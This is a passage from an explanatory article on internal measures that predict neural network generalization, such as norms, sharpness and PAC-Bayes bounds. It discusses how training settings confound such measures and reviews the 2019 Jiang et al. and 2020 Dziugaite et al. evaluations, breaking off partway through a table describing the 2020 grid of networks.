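# Causal and correlational evidence for internal predictors of neural network generalization

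## Internal predictors of generalization and how training settings confound them

A neural network learns from a fixed set of examples, and people then use it on inputs that were not in the set. It usually makes more mistakes on the new inputs. The generalization gap is the size of that difference: the model's error on new data minus its error on its training data. A network that mislabels 1% of its training images and 13% of new ones has a gap of 12 percentage points. Write w for the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), L(w) for its error rate on new data and L̂(w) for its error rate on the training set. Then

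gap(w) = L(w) − L̂(w)

Training error alone does not determine the generalization gap. Large networks often have more weights than training examples, so many weight settings fit the training set perfectly, and some of them do badly on other data. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017) deliberately produced such settings in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*. They trained networks on 10,000 correctly labelled pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, mixed with varying numbers of randomly labelled pictures. The networks always reached zero error on the correctly labelled pictures, but their error on new pictures grew with the number of random labels.

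The good and bad solutions must differ somewhere in their weights, and researchers have proposed dozens of quantities to detect the difference. An internal signal is any quantity calculated from a model's weights, activations or loss surface and used to predict its behaviour. (Activations are the intermediate values a network computes between input and output; the loss surface is the training loss as a function of the weights.) A generalization measure is an internal signal that gives one number per trained network and is meant to rise with the generalization gap. Some measures come from theorems that give an upper limit on the error, and others come from experiments. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) compares 40 measures, treats both kinds alike, and sets one condition, that the calculation may use the trained model, the optimizer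 and the training data but no validation set.

That condition matters because a held-out test set's direct estimate of error relies on the assumption that test examples and later inputs are independent draws from one distribution. The estimate is hard to beat for new data from the same source as the training data, but when the assumption fails, good test results can mean very little. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) gives the example of a vision system that normally recognises cows with high accuracy but may miss one on a beach, because cows and beaches seldom appeared together in training. Developers cannot collect held-out data for every condition of use, and some of those conditions will not exist until after release. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues, 2026) describes a useful measure as one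 that would indicate which trained models are likely to keep a small gap on altered images before they are tested on any.

Researchers also study internal predictors to learn why networks generalize. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) points out that a held-out estimate is precise but depends on every detail of the learned weights and the data. The estimate gives one network's error but doesn't explain it. A measure that worked across many networks would at least narrow down the possible explanations.

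### The main families of measures

The oldest idea is to count parameters, because a network with more weights can fit more patterns by accident. Learning theory refines the count into the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of models can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can split three suitably placed points in every way but never four, so their VC dimension is three. For common networks, the VC dimension grows roughly as the number of weights times the number of layers. Generalization in practice does not follow these measures. In one of the experiments by Neyshabur and colleagues, 32 hidden units were enough to fit a set of handwritten digits, yet networks with more units made fewer errors on new digits. A parameter count also can't be used to distinguish a network trained on true labels from one of the same size trained on random labels.

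Weight norms replace the number of weights with their size. The simplest is the sum of squares,

‖w‖² = w₁² + w₂² + w₃² + …

Related norms include the distance the weights have moved from their starting values, the product of the layers' spectral norms (the most each layer can stretch its input), and the path norm, which multiplies the squared weights along each route from input to output and sums the results. All norms depend on the scale of the weights, but the error rate does not have to. Scaling down every weight by the same factor shrinks the outputs without changing the highest-scoring class. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, adds to this problem because once a network classifies every training example correctly, the loss can keep falling only if the outputs keep growing. Neyshabur and colleagues conclude that the final norm mostly reflects how far the optimization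 ran. Norms are also sensitive to details of training. In *Position*, Zhang and Louis (2025) changed only the optimizer or the learning rate, and the path norm changed by orders of magnitude while test error barely changed.

Margins are the standard correction for scale. For a single input,

margin = score of the correct class − highest score of any other class

If a picture of a cat scores 4.0 for "cat" and 2.5 for "dog", the next-highest class, the margin is 1.5. When the margin is large, the scores can shift a lot before the answer changes. Dividing a norm of the weights by a suitable power of the margin gives a quantity that does not depend on the weights' overall scale.

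Sharpness is how much the training loss rises when the weights are slightly perturbed, and flatness is its opposite. Some measures use the largest rise within a small range of perturbations, and others use the average rise over random ones. The intuition is that the loss surface for new data resembles a slightly shifted copy of the one for training data, and the shift raises the loss less at a flat minimum than at a sharp one. The idea predates deep learning. Zhang and Louis recount that it regained prominence when researchers saw that training with large batches (many examples per weight update) ended in sharper minima and worse test error.

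PAC-Bayes measures combine sharpness with a norm. The name joins "probably approximately correct", a style of guarantee that holds with high probability, to Bayesian statistics. The theory concerns a randomly perturbed network and a distribution over weights, called the prior, which the analyst fixes before seeing the training data. If the prior is a bell curve centred on zero and the perturbation is random noise of the same standard deviation σ, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of m training examples,

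expected error of the perturbed network ≤ training error + average sharpness + 4 √[ (‖w‖²/2σ² + ln(2m/δ)) / m ]

More noise shrinks the last term but usually raises the sharpness term, so the two have to be balanced. The result can be too loose to serve as a guarantee. With made-up but ordinary values of ‖w‖² = 100, σ = 0.1, m = 50,000 and δ = 0.01, the last term alone is about 1.27. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the inequality rules nothing out. According to Jiang and colleagues, almost all existing bounds fail in this way on current deep learning tasks. That is why researchers mostly use them to rank networks, and why Zhang and Louis use the words "bound" and "measure" interchangeably.

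Optimization-based measures come from the training run. One is speed, such as the number of steps a network needs to reduce its training loss to 0.1. Another is gradient noise, the variance in the weight updates that individual training examples would produce. Theory gives no clear prediction about speed. Jiang and colleagues cite an argument that faster training leads to better generalization, and experiments in which adaptive optimizers, which train faster, usually generalized worse. Nakai and colleagues add two more families to their 2026 benchmark: information criteria, which penalize a model's fit by its effective complexity, and calibration measures, which compare a model's confidence with how often it is right.

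### One correlation, two causal graphs

In the large-batch observation, larger batches came with sharper minima and worse test error. The sharpness may have caused the error, or batch size may have affected sharpness and test error separately, with sharpness itself having no effect. In that case, batch size is a confounder, a common cause that makes two quantities correlate even if neither affects the other. Batch size is also a hyperparameter, a setting that someone chooses before training, like the learning rate (the size of each weight update) or the network's depth and width. Jiang and colleagues name this confounding as a pitfall of studies that vary one or two hyperparameters and then check whether a measure follows the generalization gap.

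The two possibilities can be drawn as graphs in which an arrow means "affects":

```
Chain:   training setting → measure → generalization gap

Fork:    measure ← training setting → generalization gap
```

In the fork, the arrow from the setting to the gap is shorthand for an effect that runs through some property of the trained network. There must be such a property because, once training is over, the gap depends only on the weights and the data. The measure is a different property that the same setting also affects. Mixtures of the two graphs are possible and probably common. In a mixture, the measure has some real effect on the gap, and the correlation overstates or understates that effect.

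In an example with invented numbers, six networks differ only in learning rate. The numbers match the common belief among practitioners that a higher learning rate, within limits, gives a smaller generalization gap.

| Network | Learning rate | Measure | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 9.1 | 14 |
| B | 0.02 | 8.0 | 12 |
| C | 0.03 | 8.4 | 11 |
| D | 0.05 | 6.2 | 9 |
| E | 0.07 | 4.9 | 10 |
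| F | 0.10 | 3.5 | 7 |

The usual way to score such a measure is Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. Take every pair of networks. A pair agrees if the network with the higher measure also has the larger gap, and disagrees if it has the smaller one. Then

tau = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs

Six networks make 15 pairs, and the measure and the gap rank 13 of those pairs the same way. The two exceptions are B and C, where C has the higher measure but the smaller gap, and D and E, where D has the higher measure but the smaller gap. This gives tau = (13 − 2)/15 ≈ 0.73. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because only 20 of the 720 possible orderings of six networks, or just under 3%, would give a tau at least this high.

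The measure and the gap are correlated, but both graphs can produce this table. In a chain, the learning rate sets the measure and the measure sets the gap, with a little noise at each step. In a fork, the learning rate sets the measure and the gap separately, again with a little noise. Tau depends only on the order of the entries in the last two columns, so it is 0.73 either way. More networks of the same kind would make the estimate of tau more precise but would not show which graph is correct.

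An intervention, a deliberate change to one quantity to see what else changes, can distinguish the graphs. Suppose an experimenter could lower network A's measure from 9.1 to 3.5 while keeping its learning rate at 0.01. The gap should fall from 14 points to somewhere near F's 7 if the chain is right, and stay at about 14 if the fork is right. The table has no such network, because every low value of the measure came with a high learning rate. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen illustrate the same point with two genes whose activity has the same strong correlation with a trait. One gene causes the trait, and the other only shares a cause with it. The correlation can't distinguish the genes, but knocking out the first reduces the trait, while knocking out the second doesn't affect it.

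Without an intervention, one can still hold the suspected confounder constant. For example, one can train many networks at a learning rate of 0.03, varying only the random starting weights, and check whether the measure still ranks them by generalization. If the learning rate were the only link between the measure and generalization (a pure fork), the ranking would be no better than chance. This test improves on the table above, where no two networks share a learning rate, but it removes only the confounders that are held constant. The random starting weights still vary, and they could affect both the measure and generalization.

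### Prediction, transfer and control

When a paper reports that some signal "predicts generalization", the phrase can cover three claims, and they need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the measure predicts generalization under unchanged conditions. Someone trains a batch of networks with a certain mix of settings, finds that the measure ranks them well, and expects it to rank the next batch from the same mix. Confounding doesn't undermine this use. If learning rate drives both the measure and the generalization gap, the measure will keep predicting the gap as long as learning rate is still what varies. That may be all a practitioner needs when choosing among models from a familiar recipe.

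A stronger claim is that the signal still predicts generalization when conditions change, such as with a new architecture, another optimizer, or different test data. Suppose the next six networks all have a learning rate of 0.05 and differ in weight decay, a penalty on large weights. If the original correlation arose because learning rate affected both the measure and the gap, there is no reason to expect a correlation among these networks. If weight decay raises the measure while shrinking the gap, the measure will rank them backwards. People who want a signal because test data do not cover every condition of use need the stronger claim to hold, and success under unchanged conditions is weak support for it. Nakai and colleagues found that measures which predict well on clean images do not reliably do so on corrupted ones.

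The strongest claim about an internal measure is that changing it causes a change in generalization. In the definition that Schölkopf and von Kügelgen adopt, X has a causal effect on Y if setting X to some value gives a different distribution of Y than setting it to some other value. This is hard to test in a neural network because the measure results from data, architecture and training together, and Jiang and colleagues note that experimenters cannot set it to any value they like. Experimenters can push the measure down by adding it to the training loss as a penalty, but Jiang and colleagues see two problems with this. The penalty may make the network harder to train, in which case we can't conclude anything about the measure from a failure. The optimizer also tends toward some solutions even without a penalty, so a penalty that pushes in the same direction may bring no improvement even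 if the measure matters.

Dziugaite and colleagues cite a result that, if an outcome is the same function of its causes under all conditions, the predictor built on those causes has the smallest worst-case error over all possible interventions on them. In this sense, a causal measure is the most robust kind. They also warn against insisting on one, because a measure with no causal effect can still predict well over a wide and useful range of conditions. Their example is the support vector machine, a method for drawing a straight boundary between two classes.

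Each training example is a list of numbers x with a label y of +1 or −1. The machine learns weights w and predicts the sign of the product ⟨w, x⟩. When a straight boundary through the origin can separate the classes, the rule is

choose the w with the smallest ‖w‖ such that y⟨w, x⟩ ≥ 1 for every training example

There is a valid bound on the error of the result. If no example is longer than R and there are m of them, then with high probability the error rate on new data is at most of the order of

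R‖w‖ / √m

leaving out constants and logarithmic terms. With R = 1, ‖w‖ = 10 and m = 10,000 this comes to 0.1. A smaller norm gives a lower ceiling on the error, and it would be natural to conclude that small weights make the machine generalize.

Dividing the learned weights by 100 preserves the sign of every product ⟨w, x⟩, so the predictions and the error stay the same, but the formula's value drops from 0.1 to 0.001. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies to weights that satisfy the rule, because the shrunken weights violate the condition y⟨w, x⟩ ≥ 1. When the rule holds, 1/‖w‖ equals the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example, so the norm indicates how widely the data separate the two classes. Dziugaite and colleagues describe the norm as an effect of the data and the machine interacting. Rescaling the weights by hand after training changes the norm without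 changing the data, so the norm no longer indicates that separation.

Within its range, the norm still explains generalization better than a parameter count does. Suppose we describe the same data with longer and longer lists of numbers, and the machine generalizes equally well each time. The VC dimension grows with the length of the list, so a theory that relies on it wrongly predicts that generalization will get worse. The norm-based bound does not depend on that length. When there are far more examples than dimensions, the VC argument is enough and the norm is unnecessary. The best explanation therefore depends on the range of conditions it has to cover.

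The distance to the nearest example is arguably a better measure than the norm because rescaling does not change it. For this reason, work on neural networks usually divides norms by margins. But invariance to rescaling does not establish that a measure affects the error. A training setting can influence both the error and the ratio of norm to margin, just as it can influence both the error and the norm.

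The scores discussed so far apply to whole models and help someone choose between networks. Other internal signals apply to single inputs or answers and help someone decide which outputs of one network to trust. The margin can be used for both purposes. It is defined for each input, and Jiang and colleagues turn it into a score for the model by taking the 10th percentile over the training set, which is less fragile than the minimum. A classifier's confidence in an answer also carries some information about whether that answer is wrong. The output of a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's internal activations, may carry such information too.

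Differences in training settings cannot confound signals of this second kind, because the network is the same throughout, but properties of the inputs can. If long questions are harder and also raise some activation, that activation will be higher on wrong answers even if it has nothing to do with the mistakes. Interventions are easier here because an experimenter can change an activation while the network processes an input and observe the effect on the answer. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) suggests using such interventions to find the activations that respond to unfamiliar conditions, and then restricting the network to the components that generalize. It lists this among the field's open challenges.

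## The 2019 test of 40 measures on 10,000 networks

Most early papers on generalization measures tested them on only a few networks. Jiang and colleagues trained a large grid of networks and computed about 40 measures on each. They also proposed two scores intended to distinguish measures that explain generalization from those that correlate with it only because of the training settings.

### The grid of networks

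The grid covers seven hyperparameters with three values each. Two of them are dropout, which switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step, and the optimizer, which is the rule that turns gradients into weight updates.

| Hyperparameter | Values |
|---|---|
| Batch size | 32, 64, 128 |
| Dropout rate | 0, 0.25, 0.5 |
| Depth | 2, 4 or 8 blocks of three convolutional layers |
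| Width | 192, 384 or 768 channels per layer |
| Optimizer | SGD with momentum, Adam, RMSProp |
| Learning rate | three per optimizer (0.01, 0.032, 0.1 for SGD) |
| Weight decay | three per optimizer (0, 0.0001, 0.0005 for SGD) |

Jiang and colleagues trained one network for each of the 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. They ran this grid five times on CIFAR-10 and once on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, for a total of more than 10,000 networks. The main results come from a single run of 2,187.

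The optimizer comparisons are harder to interpret than the others because SGD's learning rates are 100 times those of Adam and RMSProp. Changing the optimizer from SGD to Adam therefore also changes the learning rate.

Two other choices removed ways a measure could misleadingly seem to predict generalization. The networks used batch normalization, which rescales the activations in each layer, and the researchers folded that rescaling into the weights before computing any measure. Otherwise, rescaling a network's layers could change its sharpness without changing its outputs. They also left out data augmentation (training on altered copies of the pictures). Augmented networks generalize better but often can't fit their training data completely, so a measure that only reflected training loss would have seemed to predict generalization by identifying the augmented networks.

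For a similar reason, each network trained until its cross-entropy reached 0.01, however many steps that took. With a fixed number of steps, networks that learned faster would have fitted their data more closely, and Jiang and colleagues found that the training loss alone can then predict the generalization gap very well. They based the stopping rule on loss rather than error rate because the error rate fluctuates more during training and can't be used to distinguish networks once it reaches zero.

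Fewer than 5% of the networks missed the target, and the researchers discarded them. The rest had training accuracy above 99%, so ranking them by generalization gap is almost the same as ranking them by test error. The control was imperfect because the researchers estimated the loss from 100 random batches, and the true values scattered around 0.01. Even this small scatter correlated with the gap (Kendall's tau of 0.15).

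### Varying one setting at a time

The 2,187 networks form about 2.4 million pairs, and most pairs differ in several settings. Kendall's tau weights every pair equally, so a measure that correlates with one influential setting can have a fairly high tau without containing any other information about generalization.

The granulated Kendall score, written Ψ (psi), uses only pairs that differ in a single hyperparameter. To calculate it for learning rate, sort the networks into groups that share the other six settings. Each group has three networks, one per learning rate, and there are 3⁶ = 729 groups. Compute tau within each group and average the results to get ψ for learning rate. After doing the same for every hyperparameter, take the mean:

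Ψ = (ψ₁ + ψ₂ + … + ψ₇) / 7

The score is positive if the measure rises with the gap, as intended, and negative if it falls as the gap grows.

A grid of four networks with invented numbers shows how the two scores can differ:

| | Low learning rate | High learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 blocks | A: measure 7, gap 20 | B: measure 8, gap 18 |
| 8 blocks | C: measure 3, gap 12 | D: measure 4, gap 10 |

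Of the six pairs, the measure correctly ranks the four with unequal depth (A–C, A–D, B–C and B–D). It ranks A–B and C–D incorrectly because the higher learning rate raises the measure but shrinks the gap. So tau = (4 − 2)/6 ≈ 0.33.

The depth comparisons, A–C and B–D, are both correct, so ψ for depth is 1. The learning-rate comparisons, A–B and C–D, are both wrong, so ψ for learning rate is −1. Ψ is the average of the two, 0. The pairs A–D and B–C, which differ in both settings, raise tau but aren't used in Ψ. In the full grid, Ψ uses 15,309 pairs, less than 1% of the total.

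Jiang and colleagues illustrate the difference between tau and Ψ with a hypothetical measure that orders networks perfectly by depth and orders networks of equal depth at random. On their data, its tau would be 0.362, because two randomly picked networks differ in depth two times out of three and deeper networks usually had smaller gaps. Its Ψ would be only 0.11, because Ψ is an average over seven hyperparameters, and a measure that scores zero on six of them can't average more than 1/7, or about 0.14.

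Ignoring ties, a measure with score Ψ ranks a fraction (1 + Ψ)/2 of the single-setting pairs correctly, so a measure with a Ψ of 0.5 ranks three out of four pairs correctly. Nakai and colleagues still use a version of the score in their 2026 benchmark.

### The conditional mutual information test

Ψ is still a correlation, so Jiang and colleagues wanted to distinguish the chain (setting → measure → gap) from the fork (measure ← setting → gap). They used an idea from Verma and Pearl's 1991 Inductive Causation algorithm, which starts with a link between every two variables and deletes a link if its two variables are independent given the values of some other variables. Any link that remains is a candidate for a causal one.

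The test has five steps:

1. Take a pair of networks and note which has the larger measure and which has the larger gap. This gives two signs, V_μ for the measure and V_g for the gap.
2. Choose a set S of at most two hyperparameters, and sort the pairs into groups by the values that the two networks have for them.
3. In each group, count how often each combination of signs occurs, and calculate the mutual information between the signs. Average this over the groups.
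4. Divide by the entropy of V_g within the groups, which is the most that the mutual information could be. The result lies between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat for every possible S and keep the smallest result.

*NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (2020), which describes a later contest that ranked its entries by a score of this kind, gives an example of the sorting step. Networks trained with learning rates of 0.1 or 0.01 and depths of 8 or 16 are sorted into four groups, each with the same learning rate and depth.

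The mutual information in step 3 is

I = Σ p(V_μ, V_g) · log [ p(V_μ, V_g) / (p(V_μ) · p(V_g)) ]

where the sum runs over the four combinations of signs. It is zero if knowing which network has the larger measure doesn't help in guessing which has the larger gap. For seven hyperparameters there are 29 choices of S: the empty set, seven single hyperparameters and 21 pairs. Because the final score is the minimum, one choice that removes the relation is enough to bring it down to zero. Parameter count is the clearest case. Depth and width together determine it, so once both are known it adds nothing, and its score is exactly zero.

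The score does not depend on the direction of the relation. Suppose the measure and the gap agree on 80% of the pairs in a group, and each sign is equally common. The four combinations then have probabilities 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, and

I = 2 × 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.25) + 2 × 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.25) ≈ 0.28

The entropy of V_g is 1 bit, so the normalized score is also 0.28. If the measure and the gap agree on only 20% of the pairs, the probabilities swap and the score is still 0.28, but tau changes from 0.6 to −0.6.

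### Which measures ranked the networks correctly

The results for a selection of measures on CIFAR-10 are below. The last column is the conditional mutual information score.

| Measure | Ψ | Tau | Information score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | −0.154 | −0.175 | 0.000 |
| Spectral bound | −0.434 | −0.537 | 0.036 |
| Distance from initialization | −0.341 | −0.263 | 0.013 |
| Norm of the weights | 0.052 | 0.073 | 0.004 |
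| Path norm | 0.311 | 0.373 | 0.024 |
| PAC-Bayes measure | 0.360 | 0.293 | 0.023 |
| Worst-case sharpness, relative to weight size | 0.516 | 0.484 | 0.054 |
| Steps to reach a loss of 0.1 | −0.279 | −0.264 | 0.013 |
| Gradient noise at the end of training | 0.292 | 0.311 | 0.033 |
| Noisy oracle, 2 points of noise | 0.487 | 0.714 | 0.164 |
| Noisy oracle, 5 points of noise | 0.256 | 0.438 | 0.050 |

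Parameter count has a negative score because deeper and wider networks had smaller generalization gaps. Most of this comes from depth, where ψ is −0.909, compared with −0.171 for width. The other five settings don't change the number of parameters, so their ψ is zero.

Jiang and colleagues were most surprised by the spectral bound, which multiplies the layers' spectral norms and divides by the margin, with some further terms. It comes from a proven theorem, yet for all seven hyperparameters, networks with a higher bound tended to generalize better. The theorem still holds, because when a bound is too loose to rule out any possible error, a network with a higher bound can still have a lower error.

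Distance from initialization also had a negative correlation, contrary to theories that solutions closer to the starting weights generalize better. Weight decay was a possible explanation because it pulls weights toward zero rather than toward their starting values, but the correlation was still negative among networks trained without it. Path norm did much better than the other norms. Its correlation was positive for every hyperparameter and almost perfect for depth, at 0.934.

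The best measure was a form of sharpness. It equals 1/α′, where α′ is the largest fraction of its own size by which every weight can change, in the worst possible combination, without raising the training error above 10%. A network that tolerates only small changes therefore gets a high value. Scaling the changes to each weight prevents them from flipping the signs of small weights. The measure's Ψ of 0.516 means it correctly ranked about 76% of pairs of networks that differed in one setting. It did best on depth (0.824) and worst on dropout (0.148). A version that used random changes instead of the worst ones scored 0.315.

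The optimization-based measures included the number of steps needed to reach a loss of 0.1. Networks that needed more steps tended to have smaller gaps, which contradicts the idea that faster training generalizes better. The number of steps from 0.1 to 0.01 had almost no relation to the gap (Ψ = −0.016). Gradient noise was a weak predictor after one pass through the data (Ψ = 0.098) but a stronger one at the end of training (Ψ = 0.292), when its correlation with the gap was positive for every hyperparameter.

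The noisy oracle, a baseline for these numbers, is the true generalization gap plus random noise with a standard deviation of 2 or 5 percentage points in the table. With 2 points of noise, its Ψ is only 0.487, because networks that differ in one setting often have similar gaps and the noise is enough to reverse their order. On such pairs, the best sharpness measure ranked the networks slightly better than this oracle did. Over all pairs it ranked them much worse, with a tau of 0.484 against the oracle's 0.714. The oracle's ranking improves more than the sharpness measure's when the networks differ more.

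Random variation in training doesn't explain these results. Over five runs, the best sharpness measure had an average Ψ of 0.512 with a standard deviation of 0.006. On SVHN, its Ψ was 0.517. The stopping point had a much larger effect. For CIFAR-10 networks stopped at a loss of 0.1, the sharpness measure's Ψ fell to 0.256, below path norm's 0.345. The main grid kept this setting nearly constant.

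Dziugaite and colleagues point out another source of error in the scores. Jiang and colleagues counted pairs of networks whose generalization gaps differ by too little for the test set to measure reliably, so luck partly determines which network appears to have the larger gap. When Dziugaite and colleagues removed such pairs from their own data, the average results of many measures improved, so the 2019 scores may be somewhat too close to zero. Jiang and colleagues also list as a limitation that all their networks were fairly small convolutional classifiers.

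The information score changes the assessment of the spectral bound more than that of any other measure. With no setting held fixed, the score depends on the size of tau but not its sign, so the spectral bound gets 0.22 and the best sharpness measure 0.17, even though the spectral bound ranks networks backwards. Much of its information comes from depth, and its score drops to 0.08 once depth is known. Taking the minimum over all choices of S puts the sharpness measure ahead, at 0.054 to 0.036. But a variant of the spectral bound that measures distance from the starting weights has a minimum of 0.056, the highest of any measure in the study, and a Ψ of −0.51.

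### Whether the scores identify causes

Jiang and colleagues varied the hyperparameters but did not intervene directly on any measure. For example, they never changed sharpness while holding the hyperparameters fixed, so the effect of sharpness itself remains unknown.

Ψ does not solve this problem. Within a group of three networks, six settings are constant and can't confound the comparison. The seventh varies, and it is the only reason the networks differ, apart from random variation in training. Each ψ therefore measures whether changing one setting moves the measure and the gap in the same direction, which can happen in a fork as easily as in a chain.

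Dropout is a likely example. More dropout usually shrank the gap but increased the distance from initialization, which gives that measure a ψ of −0.833 for dropout. It is more plausible that dropout has these two effects separately than that it shrinks the gap by moving the weights further from their starting point. Separate effects like these could also produce a strong positive score.

The study's own baseline makes the problem more concrete. For each hyperparameter, Jiang and colleagues wrote down the order that practitioners expect. Smaller batches, more dropout, higher learning rates, more weight decay and deeper and wider networks should give smaller gaps, and SGD should beat Adam, which should beat RMSProp. They then scored each order on its own hyperparameter:

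| Hyperparameter | ψ of the expected order |
|---|---|
| Batch size | 0.652 |
| Dropout | 0.969 |
| Learning rate | 0.733 |
| Depth | 0.909 |
| Optimizer | −0.055 |
| Weight decay | 0.735 |
| Width | 0.171 |

The average is 0.59. Adding up a network's seven ranks in these orders gives a single number whose Ψ is exactly this average, because only one rank varies within any group. This sum would beat every measure in the study, even though it contains no information about the trained weights. So although Ψ penalizes a measure that encodes one setting, as the thought experiment about depth shows, it does not penalize one that encodes all seven.

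It is still reasonable to take a high Ψ seriously, because the seven settings act on training in different ways, and a measure unrelated to the gap would have to track it by a separate coincidence under each one. Of the measures in the study's main results, only path norm, the best sharpness measure and the final gradient noise correlated positively with the gap for all seven. If every sign were a coin flip, that would happen to one measure in 128.

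But the coin-flip comparison exaggerates the evidence. The best sharpness measure closely resembles one that earlier researchers proposed because it followed the gap when batch size changed, so batch size was not a new test for it. The settings also have overlapping effects. For example, batch size and learning rate both change the amount of noise in the weight updates, and that noise could affect sharpness and the gap separately. The results make a causal role for sharpness more plausible, but they also fit a fork with a few shared causes.

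The information test assumes that hyperparameters affect the gap only through some measure. Hyperparameters must act through some property of the trained network, but that property may not be among the 40 candidates. If they change an unmeasured property that determines the gap, any measure that responds to the same hyperparameters will share information with the gap.

Holding two hyperparameters fixed removes only part of that shared information, since the other five still vary. Dziugaite and colleagues raise this objection and add that fixing all seven wouldn't help, because each group would then contain a single combination of settings. The score would fall to zero, which would wrongly suggest that the measure has no causal link to the gap. Jiang and colleagues give this problem and the computation required as reasons for fixing only two.

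Comparing networks with identical settings but different random seeds could avoid this problem. The five runs provide ten such pairs for every combination of settings, but the study reports only the averages and standard deviations of the scores across runs. The comparison might also be too noisy. At an error rate of 15%, the standard error on a test set of 10,000 pictures is about 0.4 percentage points, and networks that differ only in their seed may not differ by much more than that.

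After the contest adopted the test's score, rjohnson0186 (2020) objected on its forum that a number computed after training can't change how the network generalizes. *Confusion About Contest Metric* argued that in the correct causal graph, the hyperparameters would point to both the measure and the gap. Jiang replied that the test assumes "none of the hyperparameters is the cause of generalization" and that the cause is instead some quantity they all affect. The aim was to propose candidates for that quantity.

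Jiang gave the noisy oracle, which is the true gap plus some noise, as an example of a quantity that would count as causal "statistically but not necessarily in a physical sense". With 2 points of noise, the oracle's information score is 0.164, three times that of the best sharpness measure. The oracle is computed from the gap, so changing it would not change any of the network's answers. Because even a noisy copy of the gap scores well, a high score on this test is evidence only that a measure predicts the gap well and that the chosen settings don't fully account for the prediction.

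Jiang and colleagues call Ψ only a "small step" toward capturing causal relationships. Later papers make stronger claims about the information test. *Robustness to Pruning Predicts Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) presents it as a way to tell whether models generalize well because of the measure's value. In *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, Mouton (2024) takes a score of 1 to indicate a strong possibility of a causal relationship, but the noisy oracle's score also approaches 1 as its noise shrinks to zero.

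## The 2020 re-test by worst-case failure

The granulated Kendall score Ψ is an average over many experiments, so a measure can score well even if it fails completely in some of them. Dziugaite and colleagues object to averaging for this reason. They treat each measure as a theory of how the generalization gap will change when a training setting changes, and they think a theory should be judged by where it does worst. They therefore trained a new set of networks and judged 24 measures by their worst results.

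They call each experimental comparison an environment. An example is the same network trained at depth 3 and at depth 4, with every other setting equal. Training both versions several times from different random seeds gives many pairs of networks, with one network from each side. For a pair with measure values C and C′ and gaps G and G′, compute

[1 − sgn(G′ − G) · sgn(C′ − C)] / 2

where sgn is +1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative number and 0 for zero. The result is 0 if the measure and the gap change in the same direction and 1 if they change in opposite directions. A tie counts as ½. The sign-error is the average over all pairs in the environment, so it is the share of pairs in which the measure predicts the wrong direction. The robust sign-error is the measure's worst sign-error over all environments tested. Taking the mean over environments instead gives roughly (1 − Ψ)/2.

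Invented sign-errors for two measures show how the mean and the maximum can disagree:

| Environment | Measure A | Measure B |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 0.001 → 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Width 200 → 400 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Training set 25,000 → 50,000 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Depth 2 → 3 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Depth 3 → 4 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Depth 4 → 5 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Mean | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Maximum (robust sign-error) | 1.00 | 0.30 |

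Measure A has the better mean, but using it to choose between depths 4 and 5 would give the wrong network every time. Its sign-error for that choice is 1.00, whereas a coin flip would give about 0.5, so the measure and the gap are related there in the opposite direction from what the theory predicts.

### Worst-case error and causes

Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, explains that for linear models, a predictor built on the true causes of an outcome has the smallest worst-case error. This result assumes that environments can change the causes in any way, but cannot act on the outcome directly or change how the causes produce it.

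For example, suppose an outcome Y equals 2X plus noise with variance 1, and Z is a copy of Y with its own error of variance 0.01. X is a cause of Y, and Z is an effect. Under ordinary conditions Z is the better predictor, with a mean squared error of 0.01, compared with 1 for the prediction 2X. But if an experimenter can set Z to any value, the error of predicting Y from Z has no upper limit, while the error of 2X stays at 1 however X or Z is changed.

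The result depends on interventions being unlimited. If the experimenter can shift Z by at most 0.5, the worst error of predicting from Z is 0.01 + 0.5² = 0.26, which is still below 1. In *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020) make the general point that when interventions are limited in size, a predictor that doesn't follow the causal relation can have the smallest worst-case error. A low worst-case error over a limited set of conditions therefore doesn't prove causation.

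A related theorem in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (2015) shows that if some set of variables has the same relation to the outcome in every environment, the best prediction from those variables has the smallest worst-case error over all distributions that preserve the relation. The theorem does not mention causes. Causes have this stability under Bühlmann's conditions, but other variables may have it too. Bühlmann notes that inferring causes from stability usually requires very many environments or special assumptions about the data.

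As in 2019, these experiments intervene on training settings and never on a measure directly. An estimate of the gap from a second test set would therefore pass the worst-case test easily, even though it is only a copy of the outcome, like Z in the example or the noisy oracle.

Failing the test doesn't rule out a causal role either. Suppose the gap equals 2S + T, where S is sharpness and T is some other property of the network. If an extra block lowers S from 5 to 4 but raises T from 3 to 8, the gap grows from 13 to 16. Sharpness is a cause of the gap by construction, but the two move in opposite directions, so its sign-error in this environment is 1. Dziugaite and colleagues write that all causal explanations are robust once every possible intervention is included. That is true of an explanation that combines all the causes, such as 2S + T, but a single cause can still fail the test.

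The worst-case test measures how reliable a prediction is across a stated range of training settings. Dziugaite and colleagues do not try to identify causal relationships with it, or claim to.

### Ten thousand networks and a noise filter

The new grid has five settings:

| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.001, 0.0016, 0.0032, 0.0063, 0.01 |
| Depth | 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 blocks of three convolutional layers |
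| Width | 200, 250, 300, 350 or 400 channels |
| Training set size | 6,250, 12,500, 25,000 or 50,000 pictures |
| Dataset | CIFAR-10, SVHN |

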